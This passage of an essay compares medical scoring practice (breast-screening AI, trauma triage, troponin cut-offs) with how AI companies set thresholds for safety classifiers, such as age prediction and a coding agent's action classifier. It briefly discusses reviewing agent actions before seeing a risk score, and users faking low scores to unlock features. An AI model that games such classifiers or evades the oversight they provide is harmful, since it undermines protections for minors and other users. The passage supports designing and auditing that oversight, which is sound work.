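### Do radiologists trust a low score too much?

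Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the scores. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring scans, knowing that cancer was rare among them, and to look harder at high-scoring ones. They also warned that people might grow too reliant on the AI, which a 20-month trial may not reveal.

Radiologists often overrode high scores. They were instructed to recall women in roughly the riskiest 1% unless the AI was obviously wrong, but they recalled only 39% of these women. In PRAIM, radiologists rejected about half of the alerts they saw.

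There is less evidence about low scores, but PRAIM allows a rough comparison. The AI also assessed scans in the group that radiologists read without its software, so we can see what they did with similar scans when they mostly weren't using the tag.

| Scans the AI tagged as normal | Read with AI | Read without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scans | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
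| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 scans | 13 | 23 |

At the second group's rate, radiologists using the AI would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20. We would expect this if a "normal" tag made them less careful. However, a gap this large could arise by chance about one time in twenty, and the women weren't randomly assigned. Radiologists using the AI also recalled slightly more women with normal scans, which doesn't look like complacency. I would treat the gap as a reason to run a proper test, for example by hiding the tag on a random sample of scans.

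Vara showed the normal tag from the start but held back the alert until the radiologist had made a judgment, to keep the AI from influencing it. Someone reviewing an AI agent's actions could likewise decide first and see the low risk score afterward. This would take longer, and the time saved in PRAIM was considerable. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on scans tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others, though normal scans are also easier to read.

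### Too many alarms or too few in trauma care

After a serious accident, ambulance crews and hospitals must quickly decide who needs a full trauma team. They usually follow a list of criteria instead of a single score, but they can make the same two errors. Over-triage means calling the team for someone who turns out not to need it, and under-triage means not calling it for someone severely injured.

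The American College of Surgeons recommends keeping under-triage below 5% and over-triage to no more than 25–35%, according to *Inter-hospital transfer of polytrauma and severe traumatic brain injury patients*. Until 2014 it accepted higher rates of both, and *A Systematic Literature Review of Trauma Systems* still gives an over-triage limit of 50%. All these limits allow several times as much over-triage as under-triage, because under-triage can lead to a patient's death, which is worse than the staff time wasted by over-triage.

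Hospitals often fail to meet the targets. *Accuracy and influencing factors of the Field Triage Decision Scheme for adult trauma patients at a level-1 trauma center in Korea* cites Dutch rates of 10.9% under-triage and 39.5% over-triage, and a review in which under-triage ranged from 1% to 72%. Some of this variation may come from how researchers calculate the rate. The next table shows Swedish results under new national criteria, from *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation of the new national trauma team activation criteria in Sweden*.

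| | Severely injured | Less severely injured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trauma team | 40 | 104 | 144 |
| No full team | 39 | 512 | 551 |
| Total | 79 | 616 | 695 |

Over-triage was 72%, since 104 of the 144 alarms were for less severely injured patients. Under-triage was 7.1% if we divide the 39 missed patients by everyone who didn't get the team, which looks close to the 5% target. But it was 49% if we divide them by everyone who was severely injured, so the system missed about half the patients it is meant to identify. Similarly, the 12 missed minors in the earlier age example were 1.4% of the accounts judged adult but 12% of all minors.

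A triage rule can also miss more patients in practice than it would when applied correctly. At one Swiss center, under-triage was 20% and over-triage 76%, according to *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU® may significantly improve overtriage*. Applying the criteria correctly would have cut under-triage to 4.6% but raised over-triage to about 87%.

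The Swiss researchers also calculated the effect of relaxing one criterion at a time. No longer calling the team for every car and truck passenger in certain accidents would prevent 257 needless alarms and miss 8 more severely injured patients, which is about 32 alarms avoided for each additional miss. Requiring a much deeper loss of consciousness before an alarm would prevent 28 needless alarms and miss 9 more patients, or about 3 alarms avoided per miss. If missing a patient is 20 times as bad as a needless alarm, the first change is worthwhile and the second is harmful. An AI company that wants fewer false restrictions could compare its classifier's signals in the same way before changing the threshold for everyone.

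### What an AI company could copy

The easiest practice to adopt is setting a separate target for each end of the score. A company could keep the earlier 2% cap on the share of minors who get adult features, and separately limit the share of restricted accounts that belong to adults. Like the troponin researchers, it should require the whole margin of error to fall within the first limit. If the company tested 150 known minors and the classifier gave none of them adult features, the company could be about 95% confident of meeting the 2% target. If the classifier gave one minor adult features, the company would need to have tested about 235 for the same confidence.

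The company should also set a limit for when it would stop. The MASAI researchers checked their results after 80,000 women and could have halted the trial if AI-supported screening was finding only 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual 5. Similarly, the company might switch off adult features if an audit found more than a set share of minors using them.

A middle zone is most useful when it leads to a real test, as Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds assume. The second troponin reading works because a heart attack changes the level within an hour. Measuring distress again can also help, because someone's state of mind can change during a conversation. Repeating an age prediction helps much less, because age seldom changes between predictions, so a product that predicts age needs different evidence for its step-up check.

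Follow-up has to include people who seemed safe and last long enough for the harm to appear. Researchers learned through long follow-up that many suicides occur among patients rated lower risk. A company could take a random sample of the actions its coding agent's classifier allowed and check a week later whether the user had to undo them. This wouldn't catch every mistake, but it would find some that nobody noticed at the time.

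New medical tests need new cut-offs, just as moderators replacing Perspective need new thresholds. A steady troponin reading of 60 rules a patient in on Roche's older test but leads to observation on the newer one, whose rule-in cut-off is 112. Researchers who tried Google's mammography AI at 12 British sites had to reset its threshold because live scans differed too much from the earlier data, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

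### Where the comparison breaks down

Patients seldom fake a blood result, since someone having a heart attack gains nothing from a falsely low troponin reading. Error rates from a medical trial can therefore be a fair guide to error rates in later use. But the error rates an AI company measures for a safety classifier before launch are probably too low, because people start trying to fake a low score once it unlocks something they want.

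Doctors also tend to discover a missed disease eventually. A missed cancer usually grows until it is diagnosed, and the Swedish researchers could find many such cases in a regional cancer registry. By contrast, when ChatGPT mistakes a minor for an adult, the classification becomes correct once the minor turns 18, and no one records the mistake. Researchers could detect even ChatGPT Health's missing crisis banner because they had written the cases and knew the right answers.

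Consent requirements were fairly light in both breast-screening studies. The Swedish women could decline when they came for their scan, and only 172 of 106,106 did. The German women received information about the AI, but an ethics committee waived the need for consent. Still, an outside body reviewed the plan first in both countries, whereas a company can change an unlock threshold for millions of users without such a review.

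Responsibility is clearer in medicine too. Lång and colleagues left the final decision to a radiologist partly to meet established legal requirements, and noted that the law was still unsettled for an AI reading scans alone. No professional signs off on each of ChatGPT's age predictions, and Claude Code's auto mode exists so that nobody has to approve each action. If either system wrongly gives a low score, the person affected may have no responsible professional to go back to.
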